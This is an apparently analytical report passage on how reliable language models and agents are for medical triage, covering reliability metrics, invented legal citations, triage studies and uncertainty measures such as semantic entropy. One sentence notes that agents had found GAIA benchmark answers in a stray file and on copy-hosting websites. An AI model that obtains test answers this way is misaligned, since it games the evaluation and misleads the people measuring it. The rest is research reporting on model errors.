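The outcome metric is meant to separate reliability from skill. If an agent succeeds in a share p of its attempts at a task, its score for that task is (2p − 1)². Five successes in five attempts score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, because the outcome is the same every time.

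The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding a fact through several web pages. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, and they used only 26 of its 50 tasks because the other 24 had errors. Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, made tools fail at random, and had the agents rate their confidence after finishing.

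Over those 24 months, accuracy climbed steadily, but overall reliability, an average of consistency, robustness and predictability, rose only a little on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. The first version of the study covered models up to January 2026. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the team's public dashboard, has since added GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All four were clearly more accurate than earlier models, but on GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. The update also corrected the outcome metric, which had scored every task with mixed results as zero, and stopped agents from finding GAIA's answers in a stray file or on websites that host copies. The pattern may not hold for stronger models released since.

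The individual metrics are more informative than the average. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination, which a clinic needs for choosing the cases a nurse should see, improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. The discrimination score is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than chance. On the dashboard, the most accurate of the 15 agents got 80% of tasks right and scored 0.54 on discrimination. The Brier score averages the squared gap between confidence and result, and is reversed here so that 1 is perfect. The same agent's Brier score was 0.81, lower than the 0.84 it would have got by reporting 80% confidence every time.

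In tests, most agents handled tool failures well but handled reworded instructions less well, which matters in work with patients because they describe the same complaint in many ways. Larger models were often less consistent than small ones, perhaps because they have more ways of approaching a task.

How far reliability lags behind accuracy depends partly on the scale. Twelve of the 15 agents score above 0.9 for robustness, which leaves little room to improve and holds the average steady. The most reliable agent on the dashboard falls 0.13 short of a perfect reliability score and has a failure rate of 25%, while the least reliable falls 0.31 short and has a failure rate of 83%. Reliability still lags when measured by these shortfalls, but the gains are larger than "small improvements" suggests. The reliability metrics also depend partly on accuracy, since an agent that is nearly always right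 will also be consistent, and can get a good Brier score just by always being confident.

The study's evidence is weakest on rare and severe failures. Rabanser and colleagues sensibly keep safety out of the overall score, because an average would hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1%. But their severity scale counts the worst violations only four times as heavily as the mildest, against 1,000 times in the triage example, and a language model judged the violations. Five attempts at each of 26 tasks make 130 runs, so even with no violations, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 2.3% on the violation rate, and repeats of the same task are weaker evidence than fresh tasks. The results are decent evidence that accuracy can rise without agents getting much better at flagging their own failures, which is the part of the argument most open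 to doubt. But neither benchmark is medical, and a clinic can't use the results to estimate how often a triage model will miss a bleed.

### What checking costs

If people could check every output quickly, unpredictable errors would matter much less. Rabanser and colleagues think programmers widely adopted coding assistants despite their imperfect reliability because a person reviews the code before it takes effect. In their view, an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system.

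How much time a reviewed system saves depends on how long the review takes compared with the triage itself. Suppose a nurse needs six minutes to triage a message and four to check a model's answer properly. For 10,000 messages, the clinic spends 667 hours on checking instead of 1,000 on triage, saving a third of the time before counting the time spent correcting errors. Four minutes may be optimistic. To notice the question missing from the headache reply, a nurse has to do the triage herself, thinking the case through from the beginning and perhaps writing to the patient.

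Court filings are a useful contrast because they are easy to check. Language models invent legal precedents with plausible names and reference numbers, and a lawyer can usually discover this by looking the case up, but lawyers often don't. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on invented material. It listed 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to Vaquill (2026), a legal data company. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported a total of about 712 the previous December.

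People without a lawyer account for 885 of the American entries, and many of them may not know that a chatbot can invent a case. But 587 involve lawyers, who do not have that excuse. The database cannot be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings used AI or how many false citations went undetected. The problem may be easing. *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* (Keckley, 2026) reports that the number of cases worldwide fell in the second and third quarters of 2026.

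The worst recent example is a New York trademark dispute described in National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026). Steven Feldman, a lawyer for one defendant, filed a brief citing 60 cases, 14 of which did not exist. When the judge demanded an explanation, he filed a response with another false citation, then a further brief with one more while the matter was pending. He said he had put the original brief through three rounds of AI review but had never checked the citations himself. In February 2026 the judge entered judgment against his client, so the client lost without a ruling on the merits. In October she ordered Feldman to pay $38,877.59 to the opposing lawyer who had exposed the citations.

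Most penalties are much lighter. *Richards Layton Atty Fined For AI Gaffe, Firm Not Sanctioned* (Krebs, 16 November 2026) reported a $2,500 sanction against a Delaware lawyer who had not verified a brief. In October a federal judge in Brooklyn found that a lawyer had broken the rules by citing an invented case but imposed no sanction, according to Greenberg Traurig's *When Using AI Isn't An Excuse* (2026). Vaquill found a median of $3,000 among the American lawyers in the database whose entries record a sum of money. A busy lawyer who doesn't expect to be caught may find this risk tolerable.

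Checking only a sample of a model's output would often miss its errors. In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson gave about 100 legal drafting prompts to eight generations of free ChatGPT models and checked more than 8,000 of the models' citations. GPT-5.1, now an old model, hallucinated 6.57% of its citations, a higher rate than some earlier versions. At that rate, if errors are independent, a brief with 20 citations has roughly a three in four chance of containing at least one hallucinated citation. A lawyer who spot-checks five of the 20 will usually find nothing wrong.

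Software can do some of the checking. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from real legal briefs and had GPT-5 look for them with access to legal databases and the web. It caught every non-existent case and 84% of the real cases that a brief had misrepresented, but only 18.2% of wrong page references, because free databases often leave out the official page numbers. It did well when it could compare a citation with a record, but a triage service has no database that records whether a new patient has a bleed.

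The legal system also has people who are paid to find the other side's mistakes, and the New York judge deliberately rewarded one of them. No opponent checks a reassuring message to a patient. If the advice is wrong, the service may never hear of it, because the patient goes to a hospital that has no reason to report back. Checks are therefore more demanding in triage than in law, and there is less pressure to do them, yet even lawyers, whose licences are at stake, sometimes skip theirs.

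### Objections

None of this means a person should do the work instead, because the fair comparison is with the care patients get now. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan argue in their essay *New Paper* that unpredictable errors stop mattering in high-stakes autonomous work only when accuracy reaches 99.9% to 99.999%. The Danish nurses who under-triaged 3.7% of their calls would fail that standard, but Denmark still allows them to triage by telephone. If a clinic's current staff miss 10 of the 200 emergencies, system B is a large improvement, while system A doubles the number of misses.

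Using existing care as the standard also reduces the number of cases needed to test a model. If nurses miss 5% of emergencies, a model that catches 60 in a row probably misses fewer than they do, whereas showing that it misses fewer than 1% would take about 300 in a row. The comparison has to use the same kind of patients and the same definition of a miss. It should also consider how many patients a single fault can affect. A nurse who never asks how fast a headache came on endangers only her own callers, while a model used nationwide would repeat that omission with every patient, although a developer who finds the fault can also correct it everywhere at once.

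For some people, the alternative to a chatbot is no care. System A compares poorly with a good nurse, but it tells 180 of the 200 people with emergencies to get help. If more than 20 of the 200 would otherwise have stayed at home, A reduces the number of missed emergencies. This is plausible where clinics are distant or expensive, but less so where the chatbot draws people away from a free advice line. The same software could therefore save lives in one place and increase deaths in another.

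Rising capability challenges the argument more directly. If all of A's errors fell by a factor of ten, it would miss 2 emergencies and make 48 other errors, for a total of 2,048 units, less than B's. Rabanser and colleagues' own results give this challenge some support, since the most capable model from each company broke the fewest rules. They agree that perfect accuracy would make reliability redundant, but say that agents are nowhere near it. In the essay, they admit that a straight line through their data would reach full reliability in about three years, but they reject this forecast because they expect the step from 99% to 99.9% to be as hard as the step from 90% to 99%.

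Average accuracy would have to be much higher before it could settle on its own whether triage can be delegated. A system that is 99.9% accurate makes 10 errors in 10,000 contacts. If all 10 are missed emergencies, the harm is 10,000 units, more than three times that of system B, which is 90% accurate. Errors may also be spread unevenly, because developers may fix the common and easy cases first. More capable models will probably make fewer severe errors, but a clinic would still have to measure how often they occur to know. Showing that a system misses fewer than 0.1% of emergencies takes 3,000 emergencies, or about 150,000 contacts.

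Finally, liability and payment may limit delegation more than errors do. The New York judge held that Feldman would have broken the rules just by "submitting cases without reading them", so he would still have had to check the citations even if the model had never invented one. Companies are also responsible for what their software tells people. Princeton CITP's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) cites a Canadian ruling that held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot's statements. A clinic that is paid for appointments has little reason to replace them with software, however good the software is.

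Some of these obstacles depend on reliability. An insurer deciding whether to cover unsupervised triage will want to know how often the system misses an emergency and how large the resulting claims could be, and it cannot work out either from average accuracy. But where a rule requires a professional to read everything, that requirement holds however well the model performs in tests, until someone changes the rule.

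## What tests of language models in triage have found

Some of the strongest results for language models come from an emergency department in Boston. In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) gave the records of 76 randomly selected patients to OpenAI's o1 model and to two attending physicians (fully trained hospital doctors). Each listed likely diagnoses at three points: on arrival at triage, after an emergency physician had seen the patient, and on admission to a ward or intensive care. Two other physicians rated the lists without knowing who had written them, and when asked to guess, they nearly always said they couldn't tell.

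At triage, where the records held the least information, o1 named the right diagnosis or a very close one for 51 of the 76 patients (67%). The two physicians did so for 42 and 38. By admission the gap had narrowed, with o1 at 82% and the physicians at 79% and 70%. These percentages are rough because the raters gave the same score only 54% of the time, but the raters were blinded, so their disagreement is unlikely to have favoured the model. o1 dates from December 2024, and OpenAI has released better models since.

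Naming a diagnosis is a different task from triage, as Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge. A doctor who mistakes a clot in the lung for a heart attack will still send an ambulance. But if a doctor sends a woman with a headache to bed because tension is the most likely cause, he may miss a bleed. Triage depends more on whether the list of possible diagnoses includes the dangerous ones. The team tested this only on 18 teaching cases, using lists of "cannot-miss" diagnoses from an earlier study. An early release of o1 included a median of 92% of them, which was not significantly better than the older GPT-4, attending physicians or junior doctors. In about a quarter of the cases it included 62% or fewer.

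Eighteen cases are too few to rule out an advantage for the model on dangerous, or "cannot-miss", diagnoses. The preprint, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), claimed superhuman performance in every experiment. The final version dropped the word "superhuman" and listed the cannot-miss result among its limitations.

Sivanathan and colleagues object that clinicians had written even the sparse notes that o1 read at triage. This is a good reason not to expect the same results when patients type their own messages, because clinicians in Boston had already questioned the patients. It doesn't undermine the comparison between o1 and the physicians, who worked from the same notes.

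### ChatGPT Health and the 52% figure

In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested a product that patients use directly. They began two days after it launched in January. They wrote 30 scenarios, each in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and the other with added findings such as blood results and vital signs. They varied the patient's race and sex, whether friends or relatives had played the symptoms down, and whether the patient had trouble getting to care. This made 16 variants of each of the 60 versions, or 960 responses. ChatGPT Health had to recommend staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, or going to the emergency department.

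Three physicians set the correct level using clinical guidelines, and for half the vignettes they accepted either of two neighbouring levels. On the other half, ChatGPT Health did well in the middle of the scale, with 93% right for patients who needed a doctor within weeks and 77% for those who needed one within 48 hours. It did badly at both ends. It sent 65% of the patients who could have stayed at home to a doctor, though never to the emergency department, and it under-triaged 52% of the emergencies.

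The widely reported 52% represents 33 of 64 responses about two imaginary patients, a 36-year-old man having an asthma attack and a 23-year-old with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood caused by a lack of insulin. The asthma patient accounts for 28 of the 33. ChatGPT Health noted his rising carbon dioxide, an early sign of failing breathing, but treated his ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring. It also recognised the ketoacidosis but sometimes told the patient that seeing a doctor within 48 hours would be enough. These answers identified the condition but underestimated its urgency, so a model could do very well on a test like the one in Boston and still make this mistake.

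One of the journal's reviewers worried about how few emergencies the test contained, so the team added four textbook ones: a stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 responses to these cases. Pooling the old and new emergencies lowers under-triage from 52% to 17%, but that figure is no more meaningful, because it depends just as much on which emergencies the researchers happened to write. All the evidence on how often the product misses emergencies comes from these six patients. The same reviewer pointed out, in the published peer review file, that 960 responses are not 960 separate tests if the variations hardly change the answer.

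The relatives' remarks mattered less than the paper's abstract suggests. In borderline cases, they raised the share of changed recommendations from 3.3% to 13.3%, but the changes seem to reflect instability in close calls more than deference to the family. Only 21 of the 40 changes, counting those without a remark, were towards less urgent care, whereas nearly all should have been if the model had simply believed the relatives. Of the 32 changes that followed a remark, 30 stayed within the levels the physicians accepted. In urgent and emergency cases with a single correct level, under-triage was 13% with the remark and 18% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

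OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study's design "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". According to Medical Economics, the company said it had built ChatGPT Health for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, and that only a limited number of people could use it so far. The prompt in the study's supplement partly supports this objection, because it told the model to pick a letter from A to D even if it would normally ask for more information. Ramaswamy and colleagues answer that a fixed format makes responses comparable, and that a product that fails on tidy clinical descriptions is unlikely to do better on incomplete ones from real patients.

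### How the answer format changes the result

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, examined this dispute by giving the same 60 vignettes to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, most of them newer than the one behind ChatGPT Health. In one format, the models received the original prompt. In another, they received the same facts in words a patient might use and could answer freely. In a third, they received the patient's wording but had to answer with a single letter. Two language models converted the free-form answers into triage levels.

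The table shows the share of answers that under-triaged each of the four emergency vignettes. The ChatGPT Health figures cover all 16 variants of each vignette, while the figures for the six models cover only the plainest variant.

| Emergency vignette | ChatGPT Health, original prompt | Six models, original prompt | Six models, patient's wording, free answer | Six models, patient's wording, one letter |
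|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma, with test results | 81% | 0% | 38% | 0% |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 94% | 67% | 100% | 83% |
| Ketoacidosis, with test results | 31% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 0% | 0% | 63% | 0% |
| All four | 52% | 17% | 50% | 21% |

One could therefore report that these six models miss 17%, 21% or 50% of emergencies. The free answers were less alarming than the 50% suggests. For the ketoacidosis patient without test results, the models typically advised checking glucose and ketones now, being seen today, and going to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient could not test. The scale has no level for "today", so the judges usually scored this advice as 24 to 48 hours. Across all 60 vignettes, 60% of the free answers included conditional advice like this, and 37% included a question for the patient. These figures are approximate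 because they come from a keyword search.

Asking models to answer with a letter can also make them look less safe. In a separate experiment with a newly written asthma case, GPT-5.2 and two Gemini models each chose the letter for emergency care in at most 6 of 25 attempts, but recommended emergency care all 25 times when they could answer freely. Two Claude models answered correctly in both formats. The October version of the paper withdraws an earlier version's general claim, based on such results, that natural conversation improves triage, because free answers scored slightly worse than the original prompt across the 60 original vignettes (79% against 82%).

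Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge limits to their comparison. The models generated a new answer for each format, so their advice may have changed, as well as how it was scored. The researchers also could not test ChatGPT Health, which was unavailable in Australia, where they work. In the original data, ChatGPT Health missed one of the four emergencies on the plainest variants, but four responses are far too few to compare with the six models' 17%.

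52% is therefore not a usable estimate of how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies. Every model, in every format, did usually rate the symptoms-only asthma patient below an emergency, but it is less clear whether that is an error. He had used his inhaler four times with only partial relief. Under the original team's guidelines, this is an emergency, but the physician who audited the replication disagreed. That physician also rated 20 of 23 sampled answers as safe, though this was one person's view of a sample chosen to be difficult.

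The dispute has less bearing on another finding by Ramaswamy and colleagues, which concerns a banner that is separate from the letter the model had to choose. ChatGPT displays this banner, which gives a crisis line, when it detects a risk of suicide. For a 27-year-old who had thought about taking a lot of pills, the banner appeared in all 16 variants that described only his symptoms and in none of the 16 that added his normal blood results. Across seven scenarios involving suicidal thoughts, each in two versions, it appeared for only 4 of the 14 vignettes. No clinician would have guessed that normal blood results would remove the banner, so this is a better example of an unpredictable failure than the asthma case, where the model was consistent.

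The format also matters outside tests. Software that sorts a clinic's messages has to assign each one a triage level, much as a model does in the single-letter format. A consumer chatbot can give conditional advice, and "go to hospital if the pain came on suddenly" might have saved the woman with the headache even though she never mentioned the sudden onset. But such advice leaves the last step of triage to the patient, who has to read that far, recognise the description and act on it.

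### Results from newer models

The best recent test of free-text answers avoids several of these problems. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026) put 150 questions about breathing problems and lung disease to ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 in July 2026. Respiratory physicians graded the answers without knowing which model had written them. They used a scale that separated immediate emergency care from same-day care. Fifty of the questions described emergencies, whereas the 52% figure was based on two patients.

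ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 8% of the 50 emergencies, Gemini 16% and Grok 22%. The true figures may be somewhat higher, because the physicians accepted ChatGPT-5.5's advice on urgency for only 84% of the emergencies. Another 8% were neither acceptable nor counted as under-triage, perhaps because the answer gave no clear level of urgency. The figures are also imprecise because there were only 50 emergencies. ChatGPT-5.5's four misses are compatible with a long-run rate of about 2% to 19%.

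These rates are lower than 52% but still high for a service without human review. The Dutch nurses and GPs in Spek and colleagues' study appeared to do worse, leaving 46% of callers with life-threatening breathlessness outside the top two urgency levels. But the comparison favours the models, because the Dutch staff dealt with real callers, while Xiao and colleagues discarded any question too incomplete to support a clinical judgement.

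Xiao and colleagues also asked every question twice, in separate conversations several days apart. ChatGPT-5.5 gave clinically consistent answers 94% of the time and Grok 85%. A patient who asks once cannot know whether asking again would have produced different advice.

### What happens when people use the models

The tests described so far all gave the model a finished description of the case. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave each of them up to two of ten medical scenarios to work through as though the problem had come up at home. Participants named the conditions they suspected and chose one of five actions, ranging from self-care to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group. People in the control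 group could use whatever they normally would, and they mostly relied on web searches and their own knowledge.

When the researchers gave the scenarios straight to the models, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, which was worse than the control group. Critics of medical chatbots often cite this gap. The gap was smaller for choosing the right level of care, which is more relevant to triage. The models alone chose correctly in 56.3% of cases, and people using them did so in less than 44.2%, about the same as people without them. These models were therefore mediocre at triage even with perfect information, a weakness that a better model could reduce without any change in how people use it.

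The transcripts suggest that about half of the loss of accuracy in naming conditions came before the model replied and half after. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of the conversations, well below 94.9%, because people left out details or the models misread what they wrote. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 opened with a message that left out necessary information, and in 7 of those the person supplied more later. Many people then failed to use what the model told them. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and only about a third of the suggestions were right. The participants were hardly better at picking out the correct ones. One participant explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

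All three models date from 2024. OpenAI told NPR that it had since corrected some of the problems (Riddle, 2026, *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn*). It is plausible that it corrected some of the models' errors, but less plausible that it corrected the participants' errors, because a participant who overlooks the right suggestion among several wrong ones may also overlook it in a better-written reply. None of the participants was ill, which is a common weakness of such experiments. A person with a frightening pain might describe it more fully than a volunteer does, or might play it down.

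A model's scores on medical exam questions about the same conditions hardly predicted how well people did when using it. In several cases a model scored over 80% on the exam questions while its users scored under 20%. The researchers also replaced the participants with language models playing patients. These simulated patients did better than the real people, and their results correlated only weakly with the real ones. Tests on simulated patients may therefore overstate how well a triage system works with real people.

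### Small changes in wording

In Bean and colleagues' most extreme example, two participants described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar messages. The model's advice was to seek emergency care in one case and to lie down in a dark room in the other. Riddle reports that the participant directed to emergency care had written "the worst headache I've ever had" and the other had not. A nurse would also take that phrase seriously, so it was right for it to affect the advice, but the advice should not have depended so much on whether the patient happened to use it.

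In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of sensitivity on a larger scale. They had GPT-4o rewrite patient cases from sources such as an online medical forum, changing or removing the patient's gender or making the tone more emotional or hesitant, while keeping the medical facts. Physicians and five models then decided whether the patient could manage at home, whether they needed a visit, and whether they needed a test or referral. The researchers treated the majority vote of three physicians on the original wording as the right answer.

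On the original wording, GPT-4o agreed with the majority 91.7% of the time, and individual physicians did so 90.5% of the time. With the more emotional wording, GPT-4o's agreement fell by ten percentage points, much more than the physicians' did. In general, the models also recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did. ChatGPT Health also tended to send people with minor complaints to a doctor, so a clinic that automated its triage could end up with more appointments.

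Some rewrites may have changed the medical meaning, so the researchers repeated the analysis using only cases where the physicians' majority decision had stayed the same. GPT-4o still lost 3.6 points on average, and two smaller models lost 13 and 14, while the physicians gained 0.8. This selection partly explains why the physicians' results were stable. The models' losses are still informative, although GPT-4o is old and the other four are open-weight models well behind the current best. Ramaswamy and colleagues found no significant effect of race or sex in ChatGPT Health, but their test was too small to rule one out.

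### What the patient leaves out

Sivanathan and colleagues consider the handling of missing information to be the models' most important weakness. They argue that when a patient's history lacks detail, a good clinician considers more diagnoses, is more willing to investigate, and waits for the patient to answer some questions before deciding. They think a language model tends to reason from whatever it has been given, as if the patient had denied everything she did not mention.

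A made-up example shows why it is a mistake to treat a symptom as absent because the patient didn't mention it. Suppose 1,000 people write to a clinic about a headache. Ten have a bleed, and their pain came on suddenly. Another 40 had a sudden onset with a harmless cause. If half of each group mention the sudden onset without being asked, 975 messages don't mention onset, and five of those people have a bleed. Their risk is about 0.5%, half the original 1%. If a nurse asks everyone instead, 950 people say the pain came on gradually, and none of them has a bleed. If a missed bleed is 1,000 times as bad as a needless hospital visit, a 0.5% risk is high enough to justify sending all 975 to hospital. Asking them about onset would be far less of a burden.

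Sivanathan and colleagues describe a study in which Auger and Scott tested language models on 1,000 simulated headache consultations. With complete histories, the models reached the right diagnosis 97.5% of the time. When the researchers cut the information to 20% of the full history, the share of consultations in which a model recognised that it could not yet decide rose only from 5.2% to 13.8%, and the models did not consider more diagnoses. If models behave like this in practice, their confidence will be least useful in the cases where a clinic most needs a warning.

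The patients in that experiment were simulated, and Bean and colleagues' results give reason for caution about that. Evidence from the other studies is mixed. In Fraile Navarro and colleagues' test, the free answers contained more than twice as many over-triage as under-triage errors when the vignette included test results, but slightly more under-triage errors when it gave only symptoms. A cautious system would shift towards over-triage when it had less information. ChatGPT Health did so for minor complaints. Of the patients who could have stayed at home, it over-triaged 95% when given only their symptoms and 34% when also given normal findings.

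Models often asked questions and gave conditional advice in their free answers, which is also evidence against the strongest version of the argument, that models have no tendency to look for missing information. Developers may be able to strengthen that tendency without retraining a model. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues told models to reason like a frontline clinician and to consider separately how serious and how urgent a problem was, GPT-5.3 Instant scored 90% on the 60 vignettes, up from 82% with the original prompt. That result came from a single run, which tested how well the model sorts a fixed message rather than how well it questions a patient.

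Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose testing how well a model questions patients by writing the patient's answers in advance and revealing the decisive fact only if the model asks for it. They call this the most important missing experiment in the field and admit that their own work lacks it. Trials with real patients are also scarce. Sivanathan and colleagues cite a review of 4,609 studies of language models in medicine, of which only 19 were prospective randomised trials in real-world care.

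## How a model's uncertainty can be measured

Researchers have estimated a model's uncertainty from the probabilities it assigns to its words, its rating of its own answer, differences between repeated answers or between models, and activity inside the network. Every method misses some errors, and the errors it misses depend partly on why the case was doubtful.

### Reasons for doubt

A nurse who reads the woman's message about her headache could be unsure for three reasons. Nobody has asked how fast the pain came on, and asking might settle the matter. The nurse may also lack knowledge that a specialist would have, which a colleague or a textbook could supply. Finally, even among patients who give identical and complete answers, a few have a bleed and most don't, so someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable without a scan.

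Statisticians usually divide uncertainty into only two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty lies in the thing being predicted, like the roll of a die, and epistemic uncertainty comes from having limited information. The unasked question doesn't fit neatly into either kind. For a model that receives only the message, the uncertainty seems aleatoric because many different women could have typed those words, yet one question would remove much of it. Most signals combine all three reasons into one score, so a nurse who receives a flagged message can't tell from the score whether to ask a question or look something up.

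A clinic could check whether a message is missing an important detail by running it again with different versions of that detail added. For example, it could add "it came on within seconds", then replace that with "it came on gradually", and see whether the triage level changes. If it does, it is worth asking the patient how quickly the symptom came on. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) suggests extending its method to altered inputs of this kind. Someone has to know which details to try, but nurses' triage scripts already list the main questions for each complaint.

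### Token probabilities

Before a model writes each token (a word or piece of a word), it computes a probability for every token that could come next. If the model has to reply with one of four triage levels, the probability of the level it picked can be used directly as an uncertainty signal. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, announced a feature that let developers see these probabilities for the chosen token and its top alternatives in Google's models.

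A reply's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it shrinks with length. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a 10-token reply has a probability of 0.35 and a 100-token reply has a probability of about 0.00003. Researchers therefore usually average the logarithms of the token probabilities, which gives both replies the same score. Farquhar and colleagues note that this correction has little theoretical justification. Another option is to average the entropy at each token, which is high when many continuations are about equally likely. Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi (2026) point out in *Adapt or Calibrate?* that neither score needs extra computation, because the model computes the probabilities anyway.

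These scores mix uncertainty about wording with uncertainty about meaning. Even if a model puts nearly all its probability on the woman needing a routine appointment, it may divide that probability among "routine", "regular" and "non-urgent". In a reply of 150 words, perhaps two or three contain the triage decision, so they have little effect on the average. *IUQ* (2026) reports that methods based on token probabilities become less effective as the text gets longer. An omitted question has no tokens, so it does not affect the score.

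### Asking the model to rate its answer

The simplest signal is a number that the model writes when asked how sure it is. *Mind the Gap* (Testoni and Calixto, 2025) uses a two-step version, in which the model answers and then receives the question and its answer again, with a request for a certainty score. Khanmohammadi and colleagues also test a method that averages confidence over the question and ten paraphrases of it. The two-step version requires one extra call and works with any model that writes text. But the model produces the number the same way as the rest of its reply, by picking a likely continuation, and *U-Space* (2026) notes that such numbers are often overconfident.

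P(True), a method from 2022, uses token probabilities instead of a confidence number written by the model. In Farquhar and colleagues' version, the model generates several answers, then receives the whole list, followed by its main answer and a multiple-choice question on whether that answer is true or false. The score is the probability the model assigns to the option "true". Including up to 20 solved examples in the prompt improves the result. The list of alternatives also helps because it shows whether the model could easily have answered differently. But if the model answered wrongly because it lacked some knowledge, it still lacks that knowledge when it judges the answer.

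### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers differ in meaning when it answers the same question several times. A group at Oxford introduced it in 2023, and Farquhar and colleagues developed it further the next year. The procedure has three steps:

1. Put the question to the model several times, with enough randomness for the answers to vary. Farquhar and colleagues used ten answers.
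2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which another language model judges.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, rescale the totals so that they sum to 1, and compute the entropy:

SE = −Σ P(c) ln P(c)

Here P(c) is the probability of group c. If the provider does not reveal token probabilities, P(c) can be the share of answers that fall in group c. Farquhar and colleagues found that this "discrete" version works about as well.

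If six of ten replies to a message recommend the emergency department, three a same-day visit and one home care, the calculation is:

SE = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats

Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. The maximum for three outcomes is ln 3, or about 1.10 nats, when all three are equally likely, so this model's uncertainty is close to the maximum. Ten identical replies give an entropy of zero, whether they are right or wrong.

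The formula ignores what the groups mean. If one reply recommends the emergency department, three a same-day visit and six home care, the entropy is also 0.90, even though the most common recommendation is now home care. With nine replies for home care and one for the emergency department, the entropy falls to 0.33, and a clinic might let the software answer. It would probably be safer to send a message to a nurse whenever even one of the ten replies recommends emergency care. Ten replies are also a small sample. If a model recommends the emergency department in 10% of its replies, there is about a 35% chance that none of the ten will recommend it.

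Grouping by meaning takes some judgement. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, the method treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers and wrongly flagged the model as uncertain. Full triage replies differ in so many details that few would imply each other, so a clinic would do better to extract the recommended triage level from each reply and group by that. Grouping this way loses conditional advice, such as going to hospital if the pain came on suddenly.

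For longer texts, Farquhar and colleagues split the text into single factual claims and had a model write questions that each claim would answer. They then generated three new answers to each question and averaged the entropy over the questions. They tested this on 150 claims from biographies of 21 people written by GPT-4. The method could find an invented brain scan in a reply to a patient, but it cannot find an omission because it checks only the claims the reply contains.

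Sampling costs more than the previous methods. OpenAI's documentation page for GPT-6 Astra lists prices of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. If a message with instructions takes 1,000 tokens, and the reasoning and reply take 2,000, one answer costs 11 cents and ten cost $1.10. At 50,000 messages a day, roughly the number of calls NHS 111 receives, sampling ten answers instead of one would raise the daily bill from $5,500 to $55,000. But ten answers would still cost less than six minutes of a nurse's time, and the requests can run at once, so the patient would hardly wait longer.

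### Errors that repeat

Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect what they call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. In their example, a model asked which mutation the cancer drug sotorasib targets sometimes names the right one and sometimes a different one. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy averaged a discrimination score of 0.79, compared with about 0.69 for the token-based score and 0.70 for P(True), where 0.5 is chance. The method does not help when a model has learned something false and repeats it every time.

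In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) examined those repeated errors separately. They asked four open-weight models trivia and science questions and sampled 15 further answers to each question. They counted a wrong main answer as a self-consistent error if all 15 agreed with it. The table gives the range of discrimination scores across the four models and two sets of questions.

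| Signal | Errors that vary between samples | Errors repeated every time |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Classifier on the model's activations | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| The same, with a second model's activations | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

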